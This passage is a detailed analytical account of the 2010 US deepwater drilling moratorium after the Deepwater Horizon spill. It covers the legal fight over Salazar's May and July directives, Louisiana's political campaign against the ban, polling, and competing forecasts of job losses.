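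Salazar considered a moratorium that rigs could leave early by meeting fixed criteria, which was the option closest to Feldman's idea of releasing rigs as they complied. He acknowledged that it might keep some rigs in the Gulf, but rejected it because he could not yet say what the criteria should be. That is a fair reason for not publishing final criteria in July, but he could have released rigs provisionally once they passed the tests that had exposed the faults on the relief wells.

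Salazar's treatment of the economic cost was the weakest part of the memorandum. He maintained that OCSLA did not require him to weigh it, but he did so anyway and concluded that another spill would do more damage than the pause, even by the estimates of Louisiana and the plaintiffs. He was comparing the nearly certain cost of stopping with the full cost of an accident that might never happen. He wrote that deepwater drilling's safety record had generally been good, and he did not estimate the chance of a second blowout.

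The July directive also included a procedure for ending the halt early. Salazar told Bromwich to hold public meetings and report by 31 October on drilling safety, containment and spill response. If Bromwich assured him that these problems had been resolved, or reduced enough to leave "an acceptable margin of safety", Salazar could lift the suspension before 30 November. He could also extend it if investigators found serious new risks. The May directive had no criteria for an early end. Under the July directive, an operator still could not win an exemption through its own compliance, because the decision depended on Salazar's judgement about the industry as a whole.

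### A new decision or the old one?

The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) described the July directive as "the product of a new decision by the Secretary and new evidence". Southwick later wrote that the directive was "without doubt" the same as the May directive "in scope and substance", except that it gave a fuller explanation and more evidence. Feldman found that it stopped "precisely the same rigs".

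The two sides also disagreed about how much of the evidence was new. Interior pointed to 618 new documents, totaling more than 6,000 pages. The plaintiffs countered that these made up at most 22% of the record. On 1 September, Feldman found that the May record, or other documents available to Salazar by 28 May, had anticipated "nearly every statement" in the July memorandum. That may be true of the memorandum's general themes, but the tests on the relief-well preventers, the effects of the storm and the poor skimming figures, which are some of its best evidence, all came after 28 May.

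The timing of the decision is harder for Interior to explain. The drilling company Ensco had sued over the July directive, and a magistrate judge in that case examined documents the department wanted to withhold. Hornbeck's fee memorandum quotes the magistrate's conclusion that Salazar made the decision on 22 June and that the later deliberations were "after-the-fact justifications". Feldman upheld this finding. It is consistent with Salazar's public promise of a new moratorium, which he made before his staff had prepared the analysis for it. Bromwich's options memorandum is dated 10 July, two days before the directive, and cites supporting papers dated from 30 June to 10 July.

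Interior argued its case better in July, but for a decision Salazar had already made. The July directive could still be lawful, because when a court faults an agency for giving poor reasons, the agency may usually reach the same result again with good ones. On 13 July, the law professor Holly Doremus (2010) argued in *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again* that the new order should survive even if the courts had been right about the old one. The directive answered most of Feldman's complaints, but a court would still have had to decide whether Salazar had seriously considered the alternatives or had only listed them.

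### How the appeal ended

As soon as Interior replaced the May directive, it argued that the lawsuit was moot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2010), Interior reasoned that a ruling would achieve nothing because Salazar had withdrawn the order that Hornbeck challenged. Interior asked Feldman to dismiss the case and the appeals court to cancel his injunction.

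The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2010) saw "substantial reasons suggesting mootness" but said on 16 August that it needed a fuller record. It asked Feldman whether Salazar had the power to withdraw an order that was under appeal, how much of the July evidence was new, and how the two directives differed. Judge James Dennis, who had voted to give Interior its stay, dissented because he thought the case was not moot and the appeals court already had the records it needed.

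Feldman ruled on 1 September that the case could proceed. He relied on the "voluntary cessation" exception, which prevents a defendant from escaping judgment by stopping the disputed conduct unless it clearly won't happen again, and Interior had not stopped. But he also found no precedent for treating Salazar's withdrawal of the May directive as invalid, and conceded that the withdrawal had "some administrative force".

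On 29 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit used that concession to dispose of the appeal. It held that the injunction against the May directive was "legally and practically dead" because the directive no longer had any effect. Dennis dissented again. The majority did not say whether the July directive had violated the injunction, whether Interior had issued that directive to avoid review, or whether the underlying lawsuit was moot. The next day, Feldman cited the ruling when he refused Hornbeck's renewed request to enforce the injunction.

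### Was Interior in contempt of court?

After Interior lifted the July directive on 12 October, Hornbeck, Bollinger and Chouest asked for their legal fees, arguing that the department had disobeyed the injunction. On 2 February 2011, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agreed and held the government in civil contempt. It later awarded them about $530,000 in fees and costs.

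Feldman found Interior in contempt for how it had acted around the new moratorium, not simply for issuing one. The injunction had rested on faults in the process behind the May directive. Interior said it had corrected them, and Feldman allowed that "perhaps" it had. But the department had not asked him to send the matter back to it for reconsideration, had repeatedly declared that it would restore the moratorium, and had told operators to expect a new one. Legal Planet's *Contempt?* (2011), a commentary on an environmental law blog, called this theory of contempt "simply insupportable".

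A different panel of the appeals court voted two to one in November 2012 to reverse the contempt finding, and issued a revised opinion in April 2013. Southwick, writing for the majority, said that a party is in contempt only if it violates a definite and specific order. Feldman had prohibited Interior from enforcing the May directive and the notice that carried it out. He had not ordered it to seek his permission before making new rules, nor had he prohibited "a new, or even an identical, moratorium". Southwick wrote that Interior plainly intended to get around the injunction from the start, but that neither this intention nor the new order violated it. In his view, Feldman should have stated in the injunction that drilling was to resume until the court said otherwise, if that was what he wanted.

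Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod argued in dissent that the majority had looked at each act in isolation. She wrote that Interior had told the holders of some 4,500 leases about the May moratorium, but only the operators of 33 wells about the injunction. Salazar had also told the Senate that the moratorium was in place. Elrod argued that these acts, together with the promises of a new order, had the same effect as the May directive: "no one resumed drilling." She compared the case with one in which a judge had ordered a pilots' union to call off a mass sick leave. The union's leaders appeared to comply but let members see that they did not mean it, and the appeals court upheld a finding of contempt.

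The comparison is only partly convincing. The judge in the pilots' case had told the union to end the action, and its leaders deliberately made a poor attempt, whereas Interior did stop enforcing its order when Feldman told it to. He also accepted that issuing a second moratorium was not in itself contempt, so it is hard to see why announcing one should be. If Salazar had kept quiet, companies might have paid to reopen wells only to close them again in July, and closing a half-drilled well carries some danger. Elrod's argument about the notices was stronger. Interior had no good reason to tell every leaseholder about the moratorium and only a few about the injunction, although the others had no suspended wells to restart.

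Southwick's original opinion included a passage on how quickly the executive must act in emergencies, and said that the national importance of the case weakened the contempt finding. Elrod objected that courts must be able to enforce their orders even in the gravest crisis. The revised opinion drops the passage and says that the importance of the disaster favoured neither side. It also accepts that a court may sometimes punish conduct it has not expressly forbidden, if the conduct breaks the "reasonably understood terms" of its order. Elrod acknowledged these changes but warned that the ruling might still encourage parties to find creative ways round injunctions. In *Fifth Circuit Reverses District Court's Imposition of Attorneys Fees on DOI*, Dicharry and Holden (2012), two lawyers in private practice, advised that an injunction against a regulator may fail unless it anticipates how the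 regulator could evade it.

### The question no court answered

Hornbeck also argued that OCSLA did not allow a six-month halt on all deepwater drilling. If a judge had accepted that argument, Interior could not have fixed the problem by writing a longer memorandum. Southwick wrote that if Feldman had blocked the May directive on that ground, "this would be a very different case".

In the July directive, Salazar defended his reading of the Act by noting that Congress had amended it in 1978 to give the department clear authority to suspend operations that threatened serious harm. The amendment supports a broad view of the danger that can justify a suspension, but it has little bearing on how many leases one decision can cover. Salazar also told BOEMRE to issue a separate suspension letter for each affected operation, which fits the wording of the regulation better than a single blanket order.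 Hornbeck could still have replied that all the letters rested on one finding about deepwater drilling in general, with none about the individual rigs.

Ensco's lawsuit offered the best chance of a ruling on whether the Secretary may suspend a whole class of wells, because it challenged the July directive directly and a drilling company had brought it. Texas filed another suit in August. Interior lifted the directive on the day further briefs were due in Ensco's case, and on 3 November Feldman dismissed the company's claims against both moratoriums as moot. In a later *Order & Reasons* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, he wrote that the government had "technically lifted the bans". By then, Ensco was fighting over delayed drilling permits, and neither its case nor Hornbeck's produced a ruling on the Secretary's power.

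## Who opposed the moratorium, and what did they do?

While the lawyers argued, a much larger group of companies and politicians campaigned to end the moratorium. Most were from Louisiana, and the politicians included both Democrats and Republicans. The big oil companies mostly left the public argument to their suppliers.

### Why the suppliers led

Oil companies with finished wells still earned income from the Gulf, but companies that served drilling rigs could lose their work as soon as the rigs stopped. The Houma Times quoted the owner of a Louisiana yard whose client moved out "within hours" of the announcement, leaving his 30 workers with nothing to do there. The Offshore Marine Services Association, which represented more than 250 companies, filed a brief supporting Hornbeck when the Interior Department tried to have the case dismissed.

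Suppliers were probably also freer to sue than oil companies, which depended on Interior for permits and so had good reason to avoid a fight with the department. And while BP's oil was washing ashore, a Louisiana shipyard made a more sympathetic plaintiff than an oil company.

Senator Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, emphasized the harm to small businesses. At a hearing in September, she said that the moratorium was "not hurting big oil" but was hurting the sandwich shops, motels and corner groceries of south Louisiana, according to a transcript published by the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship (2014).

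The court cases support the contrast fairly well. No major oil company joined Hornbeck's suit, and Ensco, which challenged the July directive, was a drilling contractor. The contrast is weaker outside court. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the national trade association that includes the largest oil companies, publicised the campaign on its website all summer. Oil producers also appeared under their own names. Hart Energy's *No jobs no peace* lists the chief executive of Stone Energy, a Louisiana producer, among the announced speakers at the campaign's main rally.

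BP itself stood to gain if the moratorium ended. A federal official told HuffPost that two of the 33 halted rigs were working under BP leases and two more under leases BP shared with Devon. BP set up a $100 million charitable fund on 30 July for rig workers facing hardship because of the moratorium, according to the National Oil Spill Commission's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*.

Landrieu had a better case when she spoke of the independents, oil producers smaller than companies such as Shell and Chevron. She put extracts from an industry study into the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2010), which show that independents were the largest shareholders in 52% of the Gulf's deepwater leases. But the study's estimate she quoted, $147 billion in lost public revenue over ten years, was for shutting independents out of the Gulf altogether, a much more severe measure than a six-month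 halt.

Companies that drilled in shallow water joined the campaign although the moratorium did not apply to them. Interior approved very few of their permits after the spill. Landrieu counted 49 new shallow-water wells approved in the five months before the moratorium and seven in the five months after, although she also gave the second figure as five. The complaint predated the moratorium. On 21 May, Mississippi's two Republican senators asked Salazar to start issuing shallow-water permits again, in a letter published by Senator Roger Wicker's office (*Cochran and Wicker*, 2010). Salazar lifted the formal freeze on those permits in June, but the new safety rules and slow approvals kept these firms allied with the deepwater suppliers.

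Business groups with no direct stake in drilling broadened the campaign. On 2 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, filed a brief asking the appeals court to uphold Feldman's injunction. Landrieu and 29 regional organisations signed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges 5th Circuit to Uphold Halt to Offshore Drilling Moratorium* (2010) lists organisations from Houston to Mobile, including an association of crop producers.

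### From the first letters to the Lafayette rally

Governor Jindal wrote to Obama and Salazar on 2 June, three days after the moratorium took effect. He noted that 22 of the 33 rigs were off Louisiana and passed on a state estimate that the halt would cost 3,000 to 6,000 jobs within two or three weeks. He also warned that rigs might move abroad. He urged Washington to quickly ensure that deepwater rigs complied with the regulations, but did not ask for a return to the old arrangements.

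The next day, Senator David Vitter made the more specific proposal of inspecting all the affected rigs immediately. Rigs "would be shut down if inspections identified safety problems, but not otherwise", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Louisiana lawmakers see harm from deepwater moratorium*. His proposal was close to the rig-by-rig alternative that Feldman later faulted Interior for ignoring, but when Vitter made it, nobody knew what the inspectors should look for.

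The Louisiana House voted 92–0 to ask Salazar to end the moratorium, according to *Thank you President Obama* (2010) on Democrat2Democrat, a blog hostile to Jindal. On 20 June, the day before the hearing in Hornbeck's case, the state filed a brief. Its lawyers argued that Interior had broken the law by giving the Gulf states no part in the decision, and that it could enforce its existing rules without a moratorium, according to Van Ryan's summary for API, *Jindal Files Brief Challenging the Drilling Moratorium* (2010). Grist's *Public support for offshore drilling continues to plummet* (2010) reports that Mississippi's governor, Haley Barbour, who had once lobbied for the oil industry, said on television the same day that the moratorium was worse than the spill.

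The largest public event was the Rally for Economic Survival, held on 21 July at the Cajundome, an arena in Lafayette. The Louisiana Oil and Gas Association organised it, and its website listed more than 100 contributors. Lieutenant Governor Scott Angelle led the crowd in chants of "Lift the ban!"

The Pelican Institute's *Let Us Go Back to Work!* puts the attendance at 11,000, as do Van Ryan's *Taking a Stand Against the Moratorium* (2010) and API's other publicity. LSU Reveille's *Latest oil spill news briefs* (2010) puts it at about 15,000, and Fleming, a Louisiana congressman, told the House "nearly 15,000" in *BP Oil Spill* (2010). The lower figure is more likely, because the arena seats up to 13,000 and the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010) describes it as nearly full.

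The Los Angeles Times also reported that some restaurants and workplaces closed for the rally and that bosses encouraged their staff to go. The organisers promised free T-shirts to the first 3,000 people. The turnout therefore partly reflected how well employers could mobilise their workers. Workers also had real fears of their own. A commercial diver at the rally had been without steady work since April, though he lost it because the spill had made diving more expensive, not because of the moratorium.

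As chair of the Senate's small business committee, Landrieu held three hearings on the moratorium. The first was in Washington in July and the second in Lafayette in August. Charlie Goodson, who employed 44 people at his restaurant, testified in Lafayette. He had already frozen hiring and pay, and he said he might have to stop serving lunch, which would eliminate 11 jobs. At the third hearing, on 16 September, a Commerce Department official presented the administration's own estimate of the job losses. Vitter complained that nobody from the administration had testified at the first two hearings, when the moratorium had already been in force for months.

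### The hold on Jacob Lew

A week later, on 23 September, Landrieu put direct pressure on the White House by announcing that she would block a Senate vote on Jacob Lew, Obama's nominee to run the Office of Management and Budget. Any senator can place such a "hold". The majority leader can overcome it, but only with procedural motions that use up the Senate's time, and the Senate was about to leave for the election campaign. Lew was not controversial. The Budget Committee had approved him that day by 22 votes to 1, according to Roll Call's *Landrieu Will Block Lew Nomination to Protest Drilling Ban* (2010).

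Landrieu would allow a vote on the OMB nomination only if the administration lifted or significantly modified the moratorium. But in her letter to the majority leader, quoted in *Landrieu blocks OMB nomination to protest drilling moratorium* (Snow, 2010), she also objected to "actual and de facto moratoria", meaning the shortage of permits as well as the formal ban. She met Salazar and Bromwich separately on 28 September, but neither persuaded her to let the vote go ahead.

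When Salazar ended the moratorium on 12 October, Landrieu called this "a good start" but kept her hold on Lew's nomination, saying she wanted to see whether people actually went back to work. Roll Call's *Landrieu Maintains Hold on Lew Despite End of Drilling Ban* (2010) reports that Obama's spokesman, Robert Gibbs, called the hold "outrageous" because Lew had nothing to do with drilling. Landrieu herself said that Lew was well qualified. She later told the Senate that she had placed the hold to get the administration's attention after hearings, letters and meetings had failed.

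Landrieu released her hold on Lew's nomination on 18 November, eight weeks after announcing it, and the Senate confirmed him that night. By then she had met Salazar three times in 24 hours. Interior had issued two permits in the previous week, and Salazar had promised to visit Louisiana the following Monday to explain how it would issue more. Roll Call's *OMB Nominee Confirmed After Landrieu Ends Hold* (2010) quotes her as saying that he had committed to "certainty and regulatory clarity". This was a modest gain for leaving the budget office without a confirmed director for another two months, but one beneficiary, the Shallow Water Energy Security Coalition (2010), thanked her the same day for making sure that "our voices were heard".

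### The arguments against the moratorium

Opponents most often described the moratorium as a second disaster. Landrieu told the national commission on the spill in July that it had "the potential to become greater than the first". Joey Durel, the Lafayette city-parish president, told the rally that the greatest obstacle to recovery was "man-made". This was effective because it made the spill a reason to end the ban, on the grounds that a region that had already lost its fishing season could not withstand losing its drilling as well. But it compares a loss that had already happened with one that was still mostly forecast, and it leaves out the potential losses from a second spill, which the moratorium was meant to prevent.

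Opponents also said that the government was punishing a whole industry for the mistakes of BP and its contractors. Landrieu pointed out that other coal mines had stayed open after an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia that April, and that airlines were flying again four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She had just said that she could not think of another case in which the government stopped an entire industry. The airline example contradicts that claim, though it does support a shorter stop.

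In the same speech, Landrieu wrongly told the committee that on 1 September a court had struck down the revised ban issued in July. Feldman had only refused to dismiss the case, and the ban remained in force.

The opponents' most serious argument was that rigs would leave, because a temporary ban could then do permanent damage. Floating rigs can move, and their owners lose money while they sit idle. Vitter predicted that they would go to West Africa or Brazil "and take jobs with them". A rig that signed a long contract there would not come back when the ban ended in November. If that was right, opponents had good reason to want the moratorium ended within weeks.

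The opponents' weakest argument was about energy supply. Thomas Donohue, the president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called the moratorium a threat to the country's energy security and noted that the Gulf supplied more than 30% of American oil. Representative Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, quoted in Vote Smart's *Cassidy, Louisiana Delegation Request Meeting with Salazar on Moratorium*, said it would make the country more dependent on OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. But the 30% came from finished wells. Halting new wells lowers output only later, as production from old wells declines and less new oil replaces it, and a six-month delay would have had a limited effect.

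### Who defended it

The administration replied to Jindal's letter within hours. A White House official told HuffPost that the moratorium was "surgical", that another spill would have "grave economic consequences" of its own, and that without the moratorium BP could keep exploring in deep water. The administration also proposed unemployment assistance for workers who lost their jobs because of the moratorium. This was a sensible answer to the complaint that ordinary workers were suffering for BP's mistakes, but it depended on Congress and offered little to shipyard owners.

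The environmental groups that joined the lawsuit on Interior's side argued that the problem went well beyond BP. In *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* (2010), the Natural Resources Defense Council and its allies said that MMS had routinely excused deepwater wells from a thorough study of spill risk, and that congressional hearings had shown the other major companies' response plans to be as poor as BP's. This is a good reply to the charge that the moratorium punished innocent companies.

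The groups also weighed the Gulf's other industries against oil. They cited estimates of about $20 billion a year for tourism on the Gulf coast and about $1 billion for its fish and shellfish, and said Florida's commercial seafood industry supported 108,600 jobs. These figures show how much another spill could damage. But environmental lawyers presented them in support of the moratorium, and fishing and hotel businesses were much less prominent.

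The heads of restaurant and seafood associations spoke at the Lafayette rally against the moratorium. Jim Funk of the Louisiana Restaurant Association used his speech to assure people that Gulf fish was safe to eat. Outside, about a dozen residents held signs supporting wildlife and fisheries. One of them, the radio host Porsha Evans, said that her relatives on the rigs knew what shortcuts the companies took, and that the ban should stay until someone had found out whether the rigs were safe. Rachel Guillory of Oceana, a marine conservation group, had protested in New Orleans the day before. She wanted BP to pay for retraining oil workers and said that local politicians took too much money from oil companies.

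Among the Gulf states, Florida was the most promising for supporters of the moratorium because it depended on its beaches and had little offshore industry to lose. HuffPost's *Support For Offshore Drilling Plummets In Florida* reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 51% of voters opposed more drilling and 42% supported it, down from 66% about six weeks earlier. But Floridians could oppose drilling off their own coast without campaigning to halt rigs off Louisiana.

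### Why the spill's victims did not campaign as hard

The suppliers fit well with a familiar explanation, in which the few people a ban hurts badly organise against it, while the many who each benefit a little do not organise to defend it. The explanation doesn't work well for the other side, because the spill's losses were also concentrated. An oyster grower whose beds had closed, for example, had lost as much as any boat owner.

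A better explanation is that the moratorium could do very little for that grower. It only made a second spill less likely for six months, when the first had already ruined the season, and it did not remove any oil or reopen any fishing ground. The spill's victims needed money soonest, and they had to get it from BP, which had set aside $20 billion for damage claims. Cherri Foytlin, a journalist who spoke at the rally, had waited almost eight weeks for an answer to her claim. People in her position spent time on their claims that they could have spent writing letters and attending meetings.

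Many Louisiana families also depended on both fishing and oil. Courthouse News reported state estimates of 260,000 oil-related jobs, about one in six in the state, while the Los Angeles Times put the share at one in four. A shrimper whose brother worked on a supply boat had mixed interests at best. Those who favoured the moratorium could leave its defence to the Interior Department, at least until the court blocked it, whereas opponents had to persuade the government to lift it.

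### What the public thought

Nationally, more people supported the moratorium than its opponents claimed. In a CNN poll in mid-June, 58% favoured a six-month moratorium on new drilling in the Gulf and at other offshore sites. A month later, Bloomberg reported that most Americans opposed the ban and that 73% thought it unnecessary. The Lawrence Journal-World carried the story as *73% of Americans oppose deepwater drilling ban*. API promoted the finding in *Poll* (Van Ryan, 2010), and the vessel owners' association issued a statement about it.

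Bloomberg's poll asked about a ban on offshore drilling, not the moratorium. According to Media Matters' *Bloomberg News misrepresents its own Obama/BP polling results* (2010), Bloomberg's pollsters asked whether the spill proved that offshore drilling was "just too dangerous and should be banned in U.S. waters", or whether it was "a freak accident" and drilling "can be safe and should not be banned". Someone who wanted a six-month pause followed by more drilling would have had to choose the second answer and would have counted as an opponent of Obama's policy. Mother Jones made the same criticism in *Bloomberg’s Bad Oil Drilling Poll* (2010). The poll is good evidence that Americans rejected a permanent ban, but not that they opposed the moratorium.

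After BP capped the well, Gallup asked people whether the moratorium should be lifted and found them divided. Two-thirds of Republicans wanted to lift it, while 64% of Democrats were against lifting it. Support for the moratorium may have fallen since June, when oil was still flowing, but the two pollsters asked different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain.

Large majorities in Louisiana supported drilling throughout. While the well was still leaking, Rasmussen Reports' *Louisiana Voters Strongly Support Offshore Drilling, Deepwater Drilling* put support for allowing offshore drilling at 79%. According to the extract in Prairie Pundit's *79% support offshore drilling in Louisiana* (2010), 72% would allow deepwater drilling and 19% would not. Public Policy Polling's *Oil drilling support nearly unanimous in Louisiana*, based on a survey of 403 likely voters on 21 and 22 August,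 put support for drilling at 82%, up from 77% in June, a rise about as large as the poll's margin of error. None of these questions mentioned a temporary halt, so the figures don't measure opposition to the moratorium, but they do suggest why politicians of both parties saw little risk in attacking it.

National support for more offshore drilling fell sharply during the spill and then recovered. The Pew Research Center found 63% in favour in February 2010, 54% in May and 44% in June. In CNN's polls, support fell from 57% in May to 49% in June. By August, Public Policy Polling had found a rebound in Florida and North Carolina. Its analysis, reposted in My Learning Zone's *Support for drilling back on the rise* (2010), described much of the earlier shift as temporary. CNN's figure was back to 69% the following year, according to Bud's Offshore Energy's *CNN Poll*, and Pew's later reached 65%.

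Petrol prices also rose in that time. 1130 The Tiger's *Offshore Drilling*, a radio station's report on the later Pew poll, attributes the recovery in support for drilling to this rise. Polls taken a year or more apart cannot separate the effect of higher prices from that of the disaster fading from memory. They also cannot show how much of the national recovery had happened by October 2010, when Salazar lifted the moratorium.

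## Did the moratorium cost the jobs its opponents predicted?

The moratorium almost certainly eliminated some jobs, but the collapse in employment that its opponents predicted did not happen. In the parishes (Louisiana's counties) that serve deepwater rigs, about as many people had work in the summer of 2010 as before the blowout. But BP was spending billions of dollars on the clean-up at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much harm the moratorium did by itself.

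### The forecasts

In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, the Harvard economist Aldy (2014) lists summer 2010 forecasts ranging from about 8,000 lost jobs to a million. The administration published its own estimate on 16 September in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) (the "interagency report").

In July, Joseph Mason, a professor of banking at Louisiana State University, forecast a loss of 8,169 jobs around the Gulf in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium on Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration* (Mason, 2010). In September he published a second forecast of 19,536, which Van Ryan (2010) publicised for the American Petroleum Institute in *New Study*.

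| Forecaster | Date (2010) | Funder or publisher | Area | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | Late May | The association, a trade body | Louisiana or the whole Gulf (accounts differ) | 30,000 to 46,000 |
| Dismukes, LSU | June | No funder named; on the Lafayette rally's website | Louisiana | 9,462 |
| Richardson, LSU | June | No funder named; on the Lafayette rally's website | Louisiana | 17,464 |
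| Louisiana Department of Economic Development | June | State government | Louisiana | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Mason, LSU | 19 July | A project of the American Energy Alliance | Gulf states | 8,169 |
| Interior, internal estimate | July | Federal government | Gulf Coast | 23,247 |
| Interagency report | 16 September | Federal government | Gulf states | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| Mason, LSU | 21 September | No funder named in API's summary | Gulf states | 19,536 |

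The area a forecast covers matters as much as its total. Aldy gives Dismukes's forecast as 9,462 jobs lost in Louisiana, while the interagency report gives it as 10,000 to 16,000 in Louisiana and 35,000 across the Gulf. Dismukes can therefore be quoted as predicting a fairly small loss or a very large one. The two sources also disagree about the trade association's forecast, which Aldy applies to Louisiana and the interagency report applies to the whole Gulf.

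The association's upper figure seems to come from multiplying the 33 halted rigs by 1,400 jobs each. The result is exactly 46,200, the estimate of idle jobs that Mason attributes to the consultants Wood Mackenzie. An affected rig had about 233 workers on board, so the calculation assumes that each worker supported five jobs elsewhere and that all six jobs would disappear.

Some forecasts were not credible. One investment manager predicted the loss of up to a million jobs, but oil and gas extraction and its support services employed only about 110,000 people in the Gulf states. Forecasts of 10,000 to 25,000 lost jobs were more credible. The Interior Department's own staff estimated 23,247, so critics who used numbers of that size were warning of a risk the government also recognized.

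Most of the forecasters, or their funders, had taken a side on the moratorium. Offshore Energy's *USA* reports that Save U.S. Energy Jobs, a project of the American Energy Alliance, sponsored Mason's July study, and that the alliance's president called for an end to the moratorium when the study came out. The alliance's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium on Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration* (2010) announced the results from New Orleans, which it called "ground zero of this economic disaster". The administration was assessing its own policy while still defending it in court.

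### How lost drilling becomes lost jobs

Most of these forecasts used a multiplier model. If an operator stops drilling, it buys less pipe. The boats that carry the pipe then make fewer trips and use less fuel, and the ports need fewer dock workers. People who lose pay spend less in local shops, which may then cut staff. A multiplier summarizes this chain as the number of jobs lost for each million dollars of lost business. Economists derive it from tables of what each industry buys from the others. In the Commerce Department's model, which Mason used in July, a loss of $1 million in oil and gas extraction removes about 6.8 full-time jobs for a year in Louisiana and 8.3 in Texas.

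The interagency report gives the most detailed calculation. Officials counted 46 deepwater rigs in the Gulf in April. They estimated that during the six-month moratorium an average of 15 would keep doing work it allowed and 31 would not, including four that would leave the Gulf. Each affected rig had been costing its operator about $643,600 a day.

Operators spend about half of that money on renting the rig and its crew, and the other half on supplies and outside services. The officials assumed that operators would keep paying rent on idle rigs, because most had long-term leases, but would cut 95% of the other spending. Spending on an idle rig would therefore fall by 47.5%, while all spending on a rig that left would be lost. They estimated a total loss of about $1.95 billion over six months, then subtracted $141 million in wages that idle workers would still receive, which left about $1.8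 billion.

To turn dollars into jobs, they used a figure from the White House's analysis of the 2009 economic stimulus, in which $92,136 of spending supported one job:

$1.8 billion ÷ $92,136 ≈ 19,500 jobs

They then decided that the true effect would be only 40% to 60% of this:

19,500 × 0.4 ≈ 7,800 jobs

19,500 × 0.6 ≈ 11,700 jobs

The published official estimate, after rounding, was a loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. According to a footnote, these are job-years, each equal to one person's work for a year. More people could therefore have lost work than the estimate suggests, since 8,000 job-years could mean 16,000 people out of work for six months.

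Two assumptions explain most of the difference between this range and the industry's. If all spending on the 31 rigs had stopped, the loss would have been about $3.65 billion. Without the final 40–60% adjustment, the same formula would then give a loss of nearly 40,000 jobs, well within the trade association's range. Assuming that operators kept paying for idle rigs and their crews cuts the result roughly in half, and the adjustment halves it again. The officials had evidence for the assumption about rigs because they had asked the companies. Almost all the earlier forecasters had assumed that virtually all rig workers would lose their jobs.

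Mason's July forecast is close to the official one only by coincidence. He based it on lost oil and gas output, which he put at 80,000 barrels a day for the six months of the halt, rather than on lost drilling. But the moratorium did not apply to finished wells, and the government's energy forecasters expected it to reduce output by only about 10,000 barrels a day in September 2010, and not by around 80,000 until 2011. Mason therefore counted a loss that had mostly not begun and left out the fall in drilling budgets that was already hurting suppliers.

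### The dispute over the official estimate

Five days after the interagency report, Mason published a critique. In the passage Van Ryan quotes, Mason objected that the officials had not disclosed their survey methods, that they had no good reason to subtract the $141 million, and that they had cut the result by "an ad hoc factor of 40-60 percent". He also said they left out lost output, wages and taxes. He put the cost at $5 billion in economic activity and nearly $240 million in state and local tax revenue.

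Mason's own job estimate was closer to the government's than this suggests. Dividing $1.8 billion by $92,136 gives his figure of 19,536, so he apparently used the officials' numbers, including the deduction he criticised, and left out only their final adjustment. Van Ryan mistakenly described the result as 40% to 60% higher than the official estimate. The official figures were 40% to 60% of Mason's, so his was 63% to 144% higher.

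Mason was right that outsiders could not check the survey, because the officials had promised the companies confidentiality and named none of them. They did report that the firms had direct knowledge of more than half the Gulf's drillships and semi-submersible rigs, the main kinds of floating rig. The $141 million deduction matters much less, since the unadjusted total would rise by only about 1,500 jobs without it.

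The adjustment is the most questionable part of the calculation. The officials admitted that they did not know "with precision" how large it should be, and they gave no calculation for either 40% or 60%. But they had two reasons to adjust. Standard multipliers describe lasting changes, and a company that expects work to return in six months has reason to keep its staff. BP also spent over $8 billion on the spill response in the first three months of the moratorium, compared with a fall of about $1 billion in drilling spending.

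The argument about temporary losses is sound for drilling contractors, who told the officials that they were keeping their crews. For suppliers, it was mostly a guess by analogy, and the officials expected small firms with little cash to lay off more people. BP's clean-up would have gone ahead with or without a moratorium, so the jobs it paid for don't count in the moratorium's favour. The clean-up reduced the moratorium's effect only where it employed boats and workers that the halt had left idle. Five Hornbeck vessels were employed this way in June, but the $8 billion of clean-up spending doesn't show how often this happened.

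Both sides probably also overstated the loss by assuming that companies would have drilled as usual without the moratorium. Some rigs would have stood idle anyway after such a blowout, because operators would have reviewed their own equipment and regulators would have demanded new checks.

Louisiana officials also complained that the government did its analysis only after the moratorium began, according to the National Oil Spill Commission. The criticism is fair, because an estimate published in mid-September came too late to influence either directive.

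By December, Mason was treating his forecast as a count of actual job losses. PR Newswire's *Obama Drilling Reversal Jeopardizes Trillions in Economic Opportunity* (2010) quotes him as saying that the moratorium had "cost nearly 20,000 Gulf workers their jobs as of September". That figure came from a formula, and no count of lost jobs had confirmed it.

### Did the rigs and their crews leave?

The most alarming forecasts depended on rigs moving abroad. By 10 September, more than three months into the halt, 5 of the 46 rigs had left the Gulf, according to the interagency report. Companies had reason to stay because long leases bound them and replacing skilled crews a few months later would have been expensive. Some used the time to repair and upgrade their equipment, which also gave work to shipyards.

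Aldy suggests that uncertainty also helped keep rigs in the Gulf. Interior officials kept saying the halt might end early, so an owner who moved a rig across the Atlantic risked missing the reopening. This is plausible, but it means the small number of departures is evidence only about a short halt. The companies told officials they could not keep idle rigs and crews through a longer one. Rigs left more slowly than opponents predicted, but opponents were right that departures would make a long moratorium much more damaging than a brief one.

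BP's $100 million fund for rig workers provides more direct evidence of layoffs. The Baton Rouge Area Foundation, a charity, ran the fund and offered grants of $3,000 to $30,000 to people who were working on deepwater rigs on 6 May and had lost their jobs. In the first round, in September 2010, it paid $5.6 million to 347 workers, fewer than the combined crews of two rigs like the Deepwater Horizon. In spring 2011 it opened a second round for people whose jobs had supported the rigs, such as caterers and shipyard workers, and paid 408 of them about $5.8 million.

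Together, the two rounds used little more than a tenth of the money. The interagency report had projected that the fund would replace $40 million in rig workers' wages during the six months alone. It had also estimated that an average of about 2,000 rig workers would lose their jobs or leave the Gulf, though nearly half of these were on the departing rigs, and many of them could have kept their jobs by moving with the rigs.

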